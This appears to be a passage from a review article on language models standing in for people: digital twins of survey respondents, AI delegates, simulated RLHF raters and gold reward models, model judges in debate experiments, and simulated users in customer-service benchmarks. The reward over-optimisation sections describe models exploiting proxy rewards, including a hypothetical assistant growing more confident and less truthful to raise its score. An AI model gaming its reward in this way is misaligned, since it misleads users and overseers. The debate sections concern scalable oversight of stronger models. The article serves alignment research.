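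Personal data did not help predict choices made for money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error in the economic games was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own repeated choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The twins tended to choose the option that earned the most, but people often did not. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show the values people express but not how those values translate into behaviour when something is at stake. An assistant that spends its user's money would need to know how they do.

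### The "funhouse mirrors" study

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports less favorable results. It used a panel of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about personality, abilities, economic preferences and background. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that twins of these people had already done well on tasks from the original questionnaires, with 71.7% accuracy, or about 88% of the test-retest figure. Peng and colleagues invited the panel back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy and the sharing of misinformation. In all, 1,784 people took part, and their twins answered the same questions.

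To score accuracy, the researchers divided the distance between the person's answer and the twin's by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each of 164 outcomes.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
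|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (language model) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The model was barely more accurate when given 500 of a person's answers than when given 14 demographic facts. The answers did help it tell people apart, but it still did this poorly.

Peng and colleagues then describe five systematic errors. One is insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average a twin's answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information (a distance of 0.175) than to those of the person it simulated (0.252). Part of that difference is unavoidable, since even an ideal twin would miss the random part of a person's answers. Another error is stereotyping, as the twins' answers were even closer to those of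 the model that had only demographics (0.132).

The twins also showed representation bias: they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Their ideological biases are a particular problem for alignment because the twins accepted algorithmic hiring more readily than their human counterparts and found targeted advertising less intrusive. A developer who consulted them about a new AI product would probably overestimate how favorably people would respond to it.

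The fifth distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins' answers reflected facts that the people they simulated did not know, and were less prone to some well-known biases. The twins showed no tendency to stick with a default option in a newly designed study, but they showed a strong one in a classic study that was probably in their training data.

### High accuracy with low correlation

Twins are most likely to have high accuracy but low correlation when people largely agree. Suppose 90 of 100 users want their assistant to warn them about drug interactions and 10 do not. The twins also split 90 to 10, but only three of the ten users whose twins refuse the warnings actually don't want them. The twins are right about 83 of the users who want warnings and three of those who don't, so their accuracy is 86%, but the correlation between their answers and the users' is only 0.22. An assistant that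 followed the twins would withhold warnings from seven people who want them and send them to seven who don't. Warning everybody would be right for 90 users and require no simulation.

Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern in four datasets, including the one from the mega-study. In each, predicting the average answer of the other participants was more accurate than using the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. This baseline has an advantage because it uses human answers to the same question. But it shows that a high accuracy score is not evidence that a simulator used the information it was given about the person.

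The correlation might be low because people answer inconsistently. To check, Ahn and colleagues used questions that the panel had answered twice, about four weeks apart. After subtracting the average answer to each question, they found that 61% of what remained was stable. Most of this stable part was specific to the question, such as one person's unusual liking for a particular policy, rather than a general habit of giving high or low answers. People's earlier answers to the same question recovered 58% of the question-specific part, and the twins recovered about 10%.

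Training the model on human answers made the spread of its answers more realistic, raising it from 63% to 93% of the human spread in the mega-study data. But the trained model recovered even less of what was specific to each person, so a developer who checked only the spread would have wrongly concluded that training had fixed the twins.

### Whether a twin's answers measure the same trait

Many uses of twins rely on a score that combines several answers to measure a trait, such as openness or anxiety. For the score to mean the same thing for a twin as for a person, the answers have to relate to one another in the same way. Psychologists call this measurement invariance and test it in steps. Configural invariance requires the same questions to group into the same traits. Metric invariance also requires each question to contribute to its trait to the same degree in twins as in people.

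Suppose a questionnaire measures openness with one question about art and one about new ideas. Among people, enthusiasm for new ideas is a strong sign of openness and enthusiasm for art is a weak one, but among twins the reverse is true. Configural invariance holds because both questions still measure openness, but metric invariance fails because each question's link to openness differs in strength between people and twins. A user and a twin with the same score may be open in different ways, so an assistant that relies on the score to suggest something unconventional may misjudge the user.

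Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, ran these tests on two personality questionnaires with four recent models. The twins' answers often grouped into the expected five traits only after the researchers dropped questions that had grouped with the wrong trait. Gemma 4 31B reproduced all five groups on the first questionnaire regardless of what information it had about the person. No model achieved metric invariance with people on that questionnaire. More than half of its questions contributed to their traits to a different degree in twins than in people, compared with fewer than half on the second questionnaire.

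The twins still predicted personality scores fairly well when the prompt contained relevant information, so they can be useful for forecasting. Zhang and Ma advise against treating the twins' scores as interchangeable with human ones, because a relationship between a twin's openness and another preference may reflect how the model connects the answers.

### Why the results differ

The amount of personal data cannot explain much of the disagreement, since people in the mega-study spent about 145 minutes answering questions, longer than the interviews took. Park and colleagues found that removing 80% of an interview reduced the twin's accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The content of the data seems to matter more. Zhang and Ma got nearly the same results with only the answers most relevant to personality as with all the answers, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh got better results with a few relevant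 values than with the full profile.

Park's twins had the advantage because their interviews covered work, family, religion and politics, as the General Social Survey does. Even after the researchers removed overlapping questions, the interviews contained the answers to about one survey question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Someone who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably has no supervisor at work. Hou and Wang warn that a test measures retrieval when the interview already contains the answer. Retrieval is acceptable in an assistant that is supposed to remember what its user said, but it makes the 72.8% a poor guide to performance on questions the person has never discussed. The mega-study asked many such questions.

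The choice of metric and baseline widens the gap. Park and colleagues counted exact matches, and personal data raised the score 12.4 points above demographics alone. The mega-study measured the distance between answers, and random answers already scored 0.629. Peng and colleagues point out that the two teams also calculated correlations differently. The first version of Park's study correlated each person's answers with their twin's across questions. Almost everyone rates honesty above cruelty, so a twin that does the same will score well for almost everyone. Correlating across people on a single question removes this advantage.

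Newer models may account for some of the rest, although Peng and colleagues tried several, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none improved on GPT-4.1. When Park and colleagues checked their revised twins for the distortions found in the mega-study, the twins agreed with their own person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. Twins built from demographics alone agreed more with the generic simulation than with their own person. The revised twins were still hyper-rational. On this evidence, a twin gives a reasonable guess at someone's opinion on a subject close to what they have already talked about, but it is a poor substitute for asking them about a new subject or observing what they do with money.

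### Delegates in collective decisions

A delegate has to speak for its person without knowing in advance how the discussion will go. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define a delegate as good if the group reaches an outcome worth as much to the participants as the one they would have reached themselves. They argue that the delegate need not copy the person's words.

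Jarrett and colleagues trained language models to write criticism in a particular participant's place, and tested them on records of small groups in the UK who had discussed political questions. In these discussions, each participant wrote an opinion, a mediating language model drafted a joint statement, and the participants criticised the draft before the mediator revised it. When the trained models stood in for participants, predicted approval of the final statement fell little or not at all.

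This is weaker support than it seems, because a model predicted the participants' approval and nobody asked them. When the researchers replaced only one person's criticism with a delegate's, an AI judge also found the final statements about equally close to the original whether or not the delegate had been trained. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the mediator tends to ignore unusual criticisms. A bad delegate can therefore pass the test if the person it represents would have had no influence anyway. This is most likely for people with unusual views, who most need a faithful delegate.

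*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared opinions that delegates on a public platform wrote from a stored profile of the user with opinions they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic. Opinions in the same discussion were more alike without an interview, with an average similarity of 0.745 compared with 0.649 (1 means identical). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same words. Longer profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the users who completed one may have had more distinctive views to begin with. Still, the result fits the mega-study in suggesting that the model gives generic answers when it lacks relevant information.

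People who have used an AI delegate are fairly content with it. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 Americans helped divide an AI safety budget among four priorities, using three methods of participation. They rated joining the discussion themselves at 7.6 out of 10, sending a delegate at 6.9, and giving their views to a single AI system at 6.1. They generally agreed that the delegate had represented them accurately, though one felt that theirs "was steamrolled".

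Such approval is evidence that people accept the delegate's words, but not that they would have argued the same way. Participants who joined the discussion changed their own preferred budget by 15.4 percentage points on average, and a delegate that faithfully defends what its person said beforehand will miss such changes. This problem is larger for delegates that serve for months. When Zhang and Ma simulated answers from different stages of the Covid-19 pandemic, telling the models the date and recent events hardly improved their predictions, so a delegate probably has to ask its person again.

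Faithful delegates can also have unequal influence. In 5,947 discussions among delegates of simulated people, Anthis and colleagues found that the group's budget ended up closer to the wishes of those who had told their delegate to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact figures. Delegates based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those based on Mistral Large had the least. Two people with equally accurate delegates could therefore have unequal influence because one wrote a better prompt or paid for a better model.

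All of this assumes that a delegate should do what its person would do. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) draws on an old alternative in political theory, the trustee, who follows their own judgement of what is best. If an AI representative votes for a rule that its person would have opposed, a record of the person's opinions is enough to show that it failed as a delegate, but not to show whether it was a bad trustee. The same problem affects simulations of what people would value after ideal deliberation.

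## Simulated raters in place of human feedback

A digital twin has to match one person, whereas a simulated rater usually stands in for a pool of paid raters.

Suppose the developer in the medical example uses a judge model as the simulated rater. The judge model picks the better of two replies to each of 10,000 questions. The developer trains a reward model on these choices and uses it to train the assistant. A judge then compares the trained assistant's replies with those of a reference model, and the assistant's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. The developer can repeat this process with several training methods and rank them by win rate.

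Simulated raters can help researchers compare training methods that developers will later use with human feedback, or they can supply the feedback for a finished product. A simulator can be good for one of these uses and bad for the other.

### AlpacaFarm

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulator for comparing methods. Its criterion for success is that the methods rank in the same order under simulated feedback as under human feedback.

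The simulated raters were 13 combinations of OpenAI models and prompts. Together they agreed with the majority of three human raters on 65% of pairs, and they cost $12 per 1,000 pairs, compared with $300 for human raters. A human rater whose own vote wasn't counted in the majority agreed with it 66% of the time. Both agreement rates are fairly close to the 50% that guessing would give, because raters often disagree. They would probably disagree more in a less selective pool, since the researchers kept only the 16 of 34 crowdworkers who agreed with the researchers' own judgements more than 70% of the time.

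The ranking test covered six systems built from the same small open model. The simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.94 and differed only in the order of one adjacent pair. Adding existing models such as GPT-4 raised the correlation to 0.98 but also made the test easier. GPT-4 won 70% of its human-judged comparisons and an untuned model won 7%, so almost any judge would rank them correctly.

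The simulated win rates were less accurate than the ranking of methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, ranked first of the six under both human and simulated feedback. But its model beat the reference model in 55% of human comparisons and only 47% of simulated ones. A developer relying on the simulation would have chosen the right method but wrongly concluded that its model was worse than the reference.

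### Why the simulator needed noise

Over-optimisation means training a model so far towards high reward scores that its replies get worse by the standard the scores were meant to capture. When Dubois and colleagues trained on human feedback, win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued, but when they used a single GPT-4 prompt as the rater, win rates didn't fall. A researcher relying on that prompt would have concluded that developers could safely optimise for much longer than they can.

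The GPT-4 prompt's ratings agreed with people's about as often as people agreed with one another, but they varied far too little. Dubois and colleagues measured variability as how often a new rating differed from the majority of three others from the same source. The rate was 35% for people and 10% for the GPT-4 prompt. Using all 13 simulated raters raised it to 26%, and reversing a random quarter of their choices raised it to 43%. With these changes, the win rates rose and fell as they had with human feedback. The researchers attribute this to inconsistent choices producing a worse reward model, whose mistakes optimisation then exploits.

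Reversing choices also lowers the simulator's agreement with people. If it agrees on 65% of pairs and then reverses a quarter of its choices, agreement falls to about 58% (0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25). The simulator that matched fewer human choices therefore better predicted how training on human feedback would go.

It was a worse source of feedback for training a finished product. The table shows how often people preferred replies from models trained with PPO on each kind of feedback over replies from the reference model. Before this training, the model had a win rate of 44%.

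| Source of feedback | Variability | Over-optimisation appeared | Human win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | Yes | 55% |
| 13 simulated raters, a quarter of choices reversed | 43% | Yes | 43% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 10% | No | 50% |

Ranking methods correctly is a harder test than matching labels because label agreement measures only how often a rater is wrong, not which pairs it gets wrong. Suppose two simulated raters each agree with people on 80% of pairs. One makes its errors at random, and the other makes them only when the worse reply is longer. A developer uses each rater to compare a method that makes replies more accurate with one that pads them. Over 10,000 choices, the random errors largely cancel out, and the more accurate method ranks first, as it would with people. The rater biased towards length may rank the padding method first. Training also changes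 the replies, so a rater soon has to compare pairs unlike those it was checked on. A ranking test can reveal both problems because it runs the whole process from choices to trained model.

AlpacaFarm's test covered only simple, single requests and one small model. Its simulator also relied on a judge much more capable than the model being trained, and the developer of the most capable model has no such judge. A ranking test also can't reveal a bias that people and simulators share. Both preferred longer replies in this study, and picking the best of 16 replies by reward score raised the average length from 278 characters to 570.

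### Gold reward models

Studying over-optimisation with people is expensive because each measurement requires many ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead simulated the human rater with a large reward model that OpenAI had trained on human preferences, and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model chose the better reply in 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its choices. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the gold score at each stage.

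The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score continued to rise. One way to optimise is best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For this method, the results fitted the formula

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original, and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is back where it started at *d* = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the gold score would peak when the model picked the best of about 150 replies, and the whole gain would be gone at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, with log *d* in place of the *d* inside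 the brackets.

The gold model made it affordable to measure how over-optimisation depends on the proxy's size and the amount of feedback. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more.

The setup leaves out most human errors. The gold model always makes the same choice between the same two replies, so its labels don't vary through fatigue or disagreement between raters. It is also the same kind of model as the proxies, which makes its preferences easier for them to learn than human preferences would be. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a reward model generally cannot represent human preferences exactly.

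The gold model also can't be wrong, because success is defined as a high score from it. Suppose human raters prefer confident replies even when they are false, and the gold model has learned this preference from them. An assistant that becomes more confident and less truthful will then get a higher gold score, which counts as an improvement in the experiment. Such experiments measure how far the proxy departs from the simulated rater, without testing how well raters' preferences match what is good for users.

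Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation with perfectly consistent labels, so it does not always require the label noise used in AlpacaFarm. They also showed that simple noise in the proxy's scores cannot explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, a reply that scores 2 points above average on the proxy can be expected to score 1 point above average on the gold score. This noise halves the gain but never turns it into a loss. The fall must have another cause, such as proxy errors that grow as replies become more unusual.

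Later studies have used other stand-ins for human judgement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's choices and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods without a separate reward model. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) used a gold model that correctly predicted 75.2% of human choices in its validation data. Such a model is good enough to show that over-optimisation happens, but because it disagrees with about a quarter of human choices, a small improvement in its scores may not be an improvement for people.

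### More accurate judges can train worse models

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a similar gap between a judge's accuracy and its value in training. They used pairs of Reddit stories and counted the one with more votes as preferred. They first trained a large gold judge, which agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs, and used its choices to train smaller judges. Each size of judge came in two versions, one that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict and one that gave only the verdict.

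The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size. But when story-writing models were trained on the judges' feedback, the gold judge rated the models trained with verdict-only judges higher in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one comparison, the model trained with the verdict-only judge reached a rating of 961 on a chess-style scale, while the model trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501.

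The reasoning may not be the cause, because the two versions also learned by different methods. The gold judge also gives only verdicts, so the verdict-only judges may have picked up more of its peculiarities, and a check with a different judge model was inconclusive. The results are weak evidence of which writer people would prefer, but better evidence that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs can be a poor guide to how useful it is for training.

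Researchers still validate judges mostly by measuring agreement on fixed sets. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. (AlpacaFarm's 65% would be a kappa of about 0.3 if each reply were equally likely to win.) On one dataset, the best judge scored 0.753, below the human score of 0.920. On another, the best judge scored 0.620, above the human score of 0.562. A judge can agree with people more than they agree with one another if it usually gives the typical verdict, as with the simulators that exceeded people's test-retest agreement. The most accurate judges still sometimes changed their verdict when the two replies swapped places. Combining several judges helped little when they tended to make the same errors.

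A judge can also agree with people about which outputs are better but score them higher or lower than people do. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), some models agreed with human ratings of debate speeches as well as people agreed with one another, but strong models tended to give lower scores than people did. A developer could use such a judge to choose between two speeches but not to decide whether a speech meets a standard that people set. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that a model's standard can also change between answers to the same question, depending on which pair it sees. Writing explicit criteria first substantially reduced this inconsistency.

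### Feedback from different kinds of people

These simulated raters all represent a typical rater. But pluralistic alignment, which tries to make AI systems work for people with different values, needs feedback that shows who prefers what. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) simulated such feedback in *PERSONA* with 1,586 personas. They started from US census records, added personality traits and had GPT-4 fill in details such as lifestyle.

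For each persona, the researchers took 200 questions on which people were likely to disagree. GPT-4 answered each question without seeing the persona, then rewrote the answer to suit the persona's values. This gave 317,200 pairs of answers across all personas. The researchers assumed that each persona would prefer the rewritten answer, so no simulated rater chose between the two at this stage. When GPT-4 later played the persona and chose, it picked the rewritten answer 96% of the time. This is weak evidence about what people would prefer, because GPT-4 had also written both answers.

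The human check covered 20 of the personas. Each of the 80 participants imitated one persona and chose between answers to ten questions. Agreement between GPT-4 and the participants was substantial, with kappa mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. But the participants did not have to resemble the personas they imitated. If the persona is a religious widow of 73, GPT-4 and a student of 25 might both choose an answer that mentions her faith, while a real widow might find it patronising. The check shows that GPT-4 interprets a description much as human readers do. To test whether it predicts what such people want, researchers would have to recruit people who fit the descriptions.

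PERSONA is therefore better suited to testing whether a training method can adapt to described differences than to learning what older or religious Americans prefer. It does at least specify its target, the US population. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 studies that used personas with language models and found that 43% targeted an undifferentiated "general population". If a study doesn't specify whom its personas represent, nobody can recruit the right people to check them. Only 35% of the studies discussed in their main text whether their personas were representative, and 60% used settings that were unlikely to reflect how people use such systems. A third reused existing collections of personas unchanged. The review covered leading AI conferences and searched for the word "persona", so practice may differ elsewhere.

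### Model judges in debate experiments

Simulated raters also replace people in research on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In debate, one proposed method, two AI systems argue for different answers and a less informed judge picks one. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. They want to know whether debate helps human judges, but they often use weaker language models as the judges instead.

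*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested both debate and consultancy. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a story that only the debaters or consultant could read. The table shows how often the judges chose correctly.

| | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
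| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The methods ranked in the same order with human and model judges, but the gaps between them differed. Debate beat consultancy by 10 points with human judges and 22 with model judges. Consultancy beat no help by 18 points with human judges and only 6 with model judges. Researchers testing only model judges would have correctly picked debate as the best method, but they would have concluded that consultancy barely helped and overestimated debate's advantage over it by about a factor of two.

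Even the order may not carry over to other studies. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which debates between people did not significantly improve human judges' accuracy. In another earlier experiment, debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 replaced them.

Kenton and colleagues used only model judges, which let them cover nine tasks with about five million model outputs. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also beat judges answering without help when they could not see the relevant text, but on most other tasks this second advantage was small or absent. This may be partly because, as Kenton and colleagues suspect, the judges' training had prepared them better for answering questions than for judging debates, which may not be true of people. They list the absence of human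 judges as a limitation.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic's comments help a judge decide whether a stronger model's solution to a coding or logic problem is correct. Adding a critic improved the judgements in three of five pairings of models. In these three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the solution much less often once a critic had commented. Further rounds of argument added little to the benefit of a single critique.

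The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The study does suggest looking at whether human judges check a critic's claims or simply accept them, and only observing people can show how often they check. Model judges are useful for narrowing down a long list of debate formats, but relying on a format for supervision requires testing it with the kind of people who will do the supervising.

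### Whether ratings express preferences

So far, human ratings have been the standard for judging simulated ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question the standard. Their argument has four premises:

1. Training on ratings assumes that raters have preferences about the replies and that the rating task captures them.
2. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. They also understand words such as "helpful" differently.
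3. These problems are most common with abstract, unfamiliar or value-laden questions, which alignment researchers increasingly ask.
4. A genuine preference should stay much the same when the same person answers an equivalent question.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that researchers should check whether ratings express preferences before deciding how to combine them. Their argument does not cover all ratings, since they accept that people probably have stable preferences between clearly better and worse replies.

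The fourth premise provides the test. Researchers can ask a rater the same question on another day, reword it, change the order of the options, or ask about other cases that involve the same value. Large differences between the answers suggest that the rater had no opinion, formed one on the spot or misread the task. The test can't detect a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the researchers meant "informative".

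Ghafouri and colleagues applied it to two existing datasets, counting two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with language models, 20% of the near-identical pairs rated by the same person were inconsistent. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 17% of ratings of equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

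The researchers also sorted 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges by cause, and attributed 57% to raters having no opinion and 32% to raters forming one on the spot. These figures are less informative than they look because the sorting relied partly on content. An inconsistent rating of a greeting, for example, counted as "no opinion" because people have little to judge in a greeting. The percentages also describe only ratings already known to be inconsistent.

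One reply is that inconsistency is noise, which averages out over many ratings or can be handled by a better statistical model. If someone prefers a response in 75% of contexts, they have a weak preference that a developer can reasonably train on. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for opinions formed on the spot, but argue that a rating with no opinion behind it needs different treatment. They also present evidence that the errors lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters judged requests 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of this could be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

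Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness doesn't explain the inconsistencies, which persisted among raters who passed attention checks and depended on wording and content. Even a small set of repeated questions would help, which answers the objection that repeating questions costs too much. The most serious objection is that existing training seems to work. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how common the problem is in other datasets or whether removing inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

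Ratings can also conflict with principles that a developer wants an assistant to follow. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o apply 21 principles to pairs of replies from two safety datasets. When at least one principle favoured a reply and none opposed it, human raters chose the other reply 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 9.3% and 6.9% of the cases where it had a preference. GPT-4o did so less than 1% of the time, but it had also applied the principles, so it was largely agreeing with itself. The human raters had not worked from these principles, and GPT-4o may have misapplied some of them, so not every conflict is a human mistake. But a simulated rater that matched the human choices would reproduce any mistakes in them.

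If Ghafouri and colleagues are right, a simulator's agreement with raters does not show that it is right about their values. Suppose raters have real preferences about 70 of 100 pairs and pick the longer reply in the other 30. A simulator that correctly predicts 63 of the 70 preferences and guesses at random on the other 30 pairs will agree with the raters on about 78 pairs. So will one that correctly predicts only 48 of the preferences but always picks the longer reply in the other 30. To tell the two simulators apart, a developer would have to ask the raters the same questions again and compare the simulators on the pairs where the raters' answers stayed the same. Repeating the questions to the simulators would not help, because a model set to give its most probable verdict can repeat itself perfectly without representing anyone's preference.

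## Simulated users in tests and training of assistants

A simulated user takes part in the conversation and so affects what the assistant does next, unlike a simulated rater, which judges existing replies. Suppose the developer of the medical assistant wants to know whether it asks about warning signs before reassuring anyone. The developer tells a language model to play a 50-year-old who has a sudden headache and wants to know whether to see a doctor. The model talks to the assistant for several turns, and the developer scores the conversation. The developer uses the average score over 1,000 such conversations as evidence of how the assistant treats patients.

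The simulator writes the patient's messages and may also judge the result, for example by rating how satisfied the patient would be. It can do one well and the other badly. A simulated patient who lists every symptom in the first message makes the assistant's task too easy, even if the rating is fair. Another might write realistic messages but always give 5 out of 5, in which case the ratings can't distinguish good assistants from bad ones.

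### People and models as customers

The broadest comparison with real people used τ-bench, a popular set of customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop. Each task gives the customer a goal, such as returning an air purifier, and gives the assistant a database, tools for changing it and the company's rules. A program checks whether the database ends up in the correct state. A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The assistant was GPT-5.2 throughout.

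The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models than with people. It succeeded less often with four models that developers had trained specifically to imitate people or users, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models followed the task instructions poorly, not because they were more realistic.

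Simulated customers were easier to serve. In a task about a refund for an air purifier, the person typed a name and postcode when asked, was unsure which order it was, and took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, confirmed the item and refund method, thanked the assistant and finished in three turns. When the assistant pulled up the wrong booking in another task, the person bluntly repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and moved on to another request. Overall, 29.0% of people's messages were three words or shorter, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, and 15.3% contained a polite phrase, compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's. Zhou and colleagues did not test these habits separately, so their data don't show how much each one contributed to the higher success rate with simulated customers.

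They summarise the differences in a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100, the average of six scores. Four scores compare behaviour: style, how much information users give, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to errors. For each habit, such as politeness, the score is

100 × 2 × (the smaller rate) / (the sum of the two rates)

so GPT-4o gets 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48, for politeness. The other two scores compare simulated and human ratings of the assistant, and its success rates on easier and harder tasks. When the researchers compared groups of people with one another, the index was 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0, but this average combines 87.6 for reactions to errors with 45.1 for style. Except among OpenAI's models, greater general ability did not reliably make a model a better simulator.

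Asking for more realism did not solve the problem. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and push back. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The simulators were also poor judges of the conversations. People and models filled in the same survey about each one, and GPT-5.1 rated the assistant as more human-like than people did by 55% of the scale's length. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded. The benchmark's automatic check could not replace people's judgement either, since people considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed it. Some people may have missed a mistake in the database,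 but other researchers have also found errors in the benchmark's tasks and scoring.

### Differences between groups of users

The participants in that study were mostly native English speakers in one country. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the assistant. They also ran all 115 shopping tasks with four models as the customer. The assistant's success rate ranged from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, so two developers testing the same assistant with different simulators could report results about 9 points apart.

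To compare simulated and real users, the researchers sorted tasks into six levels by how often the assistant had succeeded with simulated users in five attempts, from 0% to 100%. They then calculated

calibration error = Σ *w*ᵢ × |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|

where *h*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are the success rates with human and simulated users at level *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the share of human attempts at that level. A perfect simulator scores 0. For the American participants, the error was 15.1 percentage points.

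Simulated users led to underestimates of the assistant's success rate on the hardest tasks and overestimates on easier ones. On the hardest tasks, the assistant never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with 39.0% of people. The gaps are 30.8 and 21.0 points, or 25.9 on average. If we average the success rates before comparing them, the errors largely cancel, as they did in the surveys, and the gap is 4.9 points (30% for simulated users and 34.9% for people).

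Part of the gap on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers chose them. An assistant that succeeds at a task one time in five has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing five times in a row, so it would probably have succeeded at some of these tasks if the researchers had run the same simulator again. This selection effect does not explain the overestimate at the 60% level, although with only three tasks per level, one unusual task could strongly affect the result.

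The assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference the simulation did not show. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The difference in success remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% versus 33.4%), though only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. Because the two groups differed in race as well as dialect, the comparison cannot show that wording alone caused the difference.

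Success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. But the simulation was less accurate for some groups. Among people aged 18 to 34, the calibration error was 18.9 points for Indians and for speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English. *Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 100,000 pairs of real and simulated conversations and found that models were better at simulating people who write the way the models do, which may explain the difference.

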